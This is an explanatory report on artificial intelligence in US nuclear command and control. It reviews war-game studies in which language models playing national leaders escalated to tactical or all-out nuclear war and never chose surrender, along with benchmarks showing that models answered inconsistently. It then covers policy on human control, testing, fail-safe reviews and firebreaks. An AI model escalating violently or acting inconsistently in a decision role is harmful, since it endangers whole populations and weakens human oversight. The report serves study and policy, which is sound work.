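Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have no publicly documented role in nuclear warning, but staff could use them to summarise intelligence or draft options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had several models act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for invented nations. All the models escalated to some degree at first, and most took violent or nuclear actions in rare cases, though peaceful actions were more common.

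In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games in which newer models led rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

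| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

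*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found far less nuclear use. It put many variants of 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose actual use in under 2 per cent. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of escalation questions, and on 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

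GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games but chose them in under 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation questions. A game has many turns, which gives a rare choice more chances to occur, but the gap suggests that the set-up also matters a great deal. Language can matter too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a fictional conflict and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

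None of these experiments can show how AI would behave in real NC3. Payne's models played national leaders in a game with winners and losers, and Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions without a human comparison group. A military tool would have its own instructions, data and users. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in 2024 and found that the models could be more aggressive, but their US-China game had no nuclear options. For decision support, the instability is more worrying than any average rate of escalation, because an officer who asks once will not know that the same question might have produced a different answer a minute later.

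### How AI could reduce error

AI could also stop some false alarms from reaching the president. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and Agahi suggests AI could catch such faults by looking for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings. AI could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Hays argues that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more decision-makers.

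How much this would help depends on the design. In the Bayes example, suppose AI made each sensor's false alarms ten times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, but the 10 per cent link between their errors remained. Two alarms would then mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack, up from 9 per cent with the original sensors but well below the 91 per cent for those sensors when their errors were independent. AI would therefore be most useful as a separate check, with the original sensor readings still visible to operators. Even then, it could wrongly dismiss a real attack and leave the president less time to decide.

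Faster analysis would not necessarily give the president more time to think. If AI cut the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to two, the president could spend the other eight deliberating, or commanders could come to expect a decision eight minutes sooner. JADC2 is meant to help commanders act faster than an enemy, so the pressure would probably be to decide sooner.

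## What role AI should have: law, official policy and proposals

American officials usually respond to worries about AI in nuclear command by promising that a human will decide. They did so in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, and in testimony to Congress by Gen. Anthony Cotton in March 2025 and Adm. Richard Correll, his successor at STRATCOM, in March 2026. Congress added its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. These commitments differ in legal force and in how much of the work surrounding the president's decision they cover.

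| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Executive policy | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Non-binding political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Carrying out the president's decision, validating orders, and how weapons function |
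| Cotton, 2025 | Testimony describing policy | The same actions as the 2022 review |
| Correll, 2026 | Testimony describing policy | Human decision-making, which AI "will not replace" |

### How far the wordings reach

In the 2022 review, which has the widest scope, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers at least some warning, intelligence and planning work. But the public wording doesn't specify which of those actions are critical, and a later administration can replace the policy.

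Section 1638 is harder to undo because it is a statute, but it covers less. In the text archived by AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A person must therefore act to carry out the President's decision. The section does not require human involvement in warning or planning, and it would be hard to enforce because it sets no penalty, test or reporting duty.

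Congress also encouraged some uses of AI in the same section. In its view, AI could make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient, provided the military took care not to make its most critical systems easier to compromise. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, goes a little further in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. It interprets the section as allowing AI in early warning while humans give the final authorization.

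Cotton repeated the 2022 wording almost exactly two months into the second Trump administration, which suggests that STRATCOM still regarded it as policy. A year later, Correll made a shorter promise that left out the actions that inform a decision. It could mean merely that the president makes the final choice, or that people will keep making every judgement they make now. No public source shows that the policy changed between the two statements, and a commander's testimony describes policy but does not set it.

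### What was in force in 2026

The Congressional Research Service updated its primer in January 2026, after Congress had passed the defence act for fiscal 2026. The primer still listed the 2022 posture review as the latest, and cited only one law on AI and the human role, Section 1638.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This would be stricter than current law, which says only what "should" happen. The draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill that month, so software could still help choose what a president might strike.

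The Senate bill then stalled. A vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include limits on military AI in that year's act.

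### What a human decision leaves open

Suppose AI discards most of the sensor data as noise, merges the rest into one assessment, and picks three of twelve strike options. The president studies the result and chooses. This would satisfy section 1638, the Biden–Xi statement and the Senate's proposed ban. The 2022 wording requires more, but an officer's approval of the software's output at each stage would probably satisfy it, even if the officer never saw the original sensor data.

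The president and advisers cannot ask about a reading that the software discarded. A merged assessment may hide from them that two apparent confirmations came from one source. A ranked list makes the first option look like the recommendation, even if nobody meant it as one.

In Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that people need AI to keep up. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He worries that leaders will choose from menus of options that leave out creative solutions.

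A defender of current policy could reply that staff officers have always decided which options to present to presidents, and that software has sorted warning data for decades. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and the staff work it would replace, which also contains mistakes. But a president can ask an officer why an option is missing and usually get an answer. Getting a reliable explanation from a machine-learning model may be much harder, and language models can rank options differently when asked again.

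The president's choice is a real check on the software only if the people on the call know which parts of the briefing came from AI, have access to the underlying evidence, and have enough time to use it. None of the five texts requires any of this.

The gap is wider for conventional systems. If a wrong label from a JADC2 network reached a nuclear conference call, it could arguably count as "critical to informing" the president, but the analyst who accepted it would have had no reason to think so at the time.

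### Why officials want AI

The official case for AI rests on speed and the volume of data. In October 2024 Cotton cited growing threats, an overwhelming flow of sensor data and cybersecurity as reasons to adopt AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He added that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In his 2025 testimony, he said the aim was to use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

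Cotton also said that AI superiority "allows for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. He was speaking about capabilities in general and did not mention JADC2's nuclear line of effort. The JADC2 strategy's public text does not connect AI to the integration of nuclear forces with conventional ones.

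Correll has continued to push for AI adoption. In March 2026 he told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret large amounts of data, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In August he argued that the Pentagon must adopt AI for "decision and warfighting advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He did not say in either remark which nuclear tasks AI performs.

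Doing without AI also carries risks. Agahi points out that analysts may be unable to get through the growing volume of warning data quickly enough in a crisis, and leaving data unread can mislead a president as badly as misreading it. Kimball answers that the extra speed may weaken oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. Both can be right, since the benefit comes from reading more data and the danger from acting on it sooner. A military could in principle use AI to read more data without acting sooner, although the word "accelerate" in Cotton's testimony suggests that STRATCOM wants to do both.

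Cybersecurity is the least disputed use. Cotton wanted AI to help detect intrusions into NC3 networks, which would protect the system without affecting the choice of targets. But a false report of an intrusion could lead officials to believe that an enemy was attacking nuclear command.

Officials acknowledge the risks. Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara of the Air Force said the president will always be the human who decides on nuclear use, and another speaker quoted by TWZ expected testing, validation and oversight to mitigate some of the dangers. Gebara's assurance addresses the fear that a machine could launch missiles by itself. But critics worry mainly about what the president will have read before deciding, and the officials' answer to that concern depends on how good the testing is.

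Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for instance on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

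This is reassuring about NC3 itself but less so about the information that reaches it, because a conventional error could enter a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis and planning. Williams lists intelligence analysis and decision support among the uses of AI already entering the nuclear enterprise, and she treats the problem as more urgent than Scharre and Depp's description suggests.

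### Automated nuclear threats

All of these positions assume that a government wants to keep humans in control, but a government might want to give up that control to make a threat more believable. If Russia threatens a nuclear attack on a country that can strike back, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide, so that country may assume that Russian leaders would back down. If a machine would launch the attack automatically, they would not have that option.

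*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment that tested this idea on British members of parliament and the general public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia used automation to implement the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

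The experiment supports the logic of the threat, but it does not show that such a threat would work in a real war. Respondents read a written scenario and could take the automated system as given. Russia would have to convince NATO that the system existed, that it was switched on and that nobody in Moscow could switch it off. NATO governments might also look for ways to disable the system or to respond without triggering it. Schwartz and Horowitz regard automated launch as incredibly dangerous and present their result as a warning that states may find it tempting.

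The Soviet Union set a partial precedent with Dead Hand, or Perimeter, a system it deployed to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed its leaders. The system would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level officer. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter attack. Their purpose is defensive, unlike the threat in the Estonia scenario, but either kind of system could respond to a false alarm.

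Dead Hand also shows why the exact wording of a rule matters. It kept a human in the loop, since an officer still had to act, but software decided whether the officer had the authority to launch. An American version would conflict with the idea that only the president can order nuclear use. The Senate's proposed ban might not cover it, however, because the officer, not the software, would make the final decision to launch.

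### Testing the software and its users

Besides the nuclear ban, the Senate committee's draft would set rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in general, and these are the proposed rules most likely to affect conventional systems. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record its target-selection data and logic. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A central repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

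Such records could help an analyst find out why software had misidentified a truck as a missile launcher. Whether they would exist for a decision-support tool such as Maven depends on how the final law defines the systems it covers. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, Arms Control Today reported, while Congress was considering giving the office this extra work. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

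A policy memo, Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a more specific set of tests for AI in NC3 and in the maintenance of warheads. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's policy and nuclear offices, its research agency DARPA, and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the framework together. It could test three things:

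- how often a model invents false information, measured under realistic conditions and with data like the data it would handle in use;
- whether operators rely on it too much, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators respond when testers attack the system, for example with corrupted training data.

The second test comes closest to measuring human control. Testers could give warning crews a simulated attack in which the software makes a known mistake, then record how many crews notice it and how long they take. A second group would work without the software for comparison. If the crews with AI caught fewer errors, a human in the loop would be providing less protection than the official wording implies. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards,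 through agreements between states.

Under the memo, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would carry out the assessments. The digital office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that approves requirements for nuclear weapons, so that officials discuss AI risks when they decide on modernisation. As written, the framework would not cover conventional JADC2 networks. But the digital office runs the CJADC2 experiments, so it would be well placed to apply the same tests to any conventional tool whose output reaches STRATCOM.

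### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Congress ordered one in the defence act for fiscal 2022, covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the attack-warning system. The 2022 posture review endorsed it.

Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct such reviews periodically and to cover AI in them. Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is in use. They would also have to question old assumptions, such as the belief that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately before use. If a developer updates a commercial model every few months, the model in use may no longer be the one reviewers examined, so continuous monitoring would be needed as well as occasional reviews.

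These reviews could cover JADC2 if "related systems" included conventional networks that supply information to nuclear commanders. The 2022 law does not list such networks. Reviewers who examined only the listed systems could find that NC3 was sound and miss an AI-generated label in an intelligence summary. A better way to decide which systems to examine would be to trace the information in a simulated presidential briefing back to its original sources, although this would take reviewers into many more classified programmes.

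### Agreements with China and other nuclear states

Scharre and Depp call the 2024 statement with China a valuable first step but think much work remains. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to formally commit to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. In September 2026 he wrote that these states had so far failed to hold sustained discussions on how each would put the principle into practice.

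Verification is the main difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists memo says that countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's nuclear weapons. An inspector who saw an officer at a console could not tell whether the officer could really influence the outcome, and neither government is likely to let the other examine its command software. A commitment could still be useful without inspections if the two sides explained what they meant by human control and which uses of AI they ruled out. It would be least effective against a government that had decided to use automation as a threat.

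Kimball also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. In an American system, such a barrier might prevent an AI agent in a conventional network from sending commands to a nuclear one. This could apply directly to JADC2, because engineers would have to install the barrier where the networks meet. But it would block only commands, so it would not stop an officer from reading a mistaken assessment aloud on a conference call.

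His last proposal is for nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would not depend on controlling AI. Leaders would have more time to question a warning, whatever software had produced it. However, a country that waits may lose some of its land-based missiles to a real attack, so it would have to rely on its submarines and surviving communications to retaliate.
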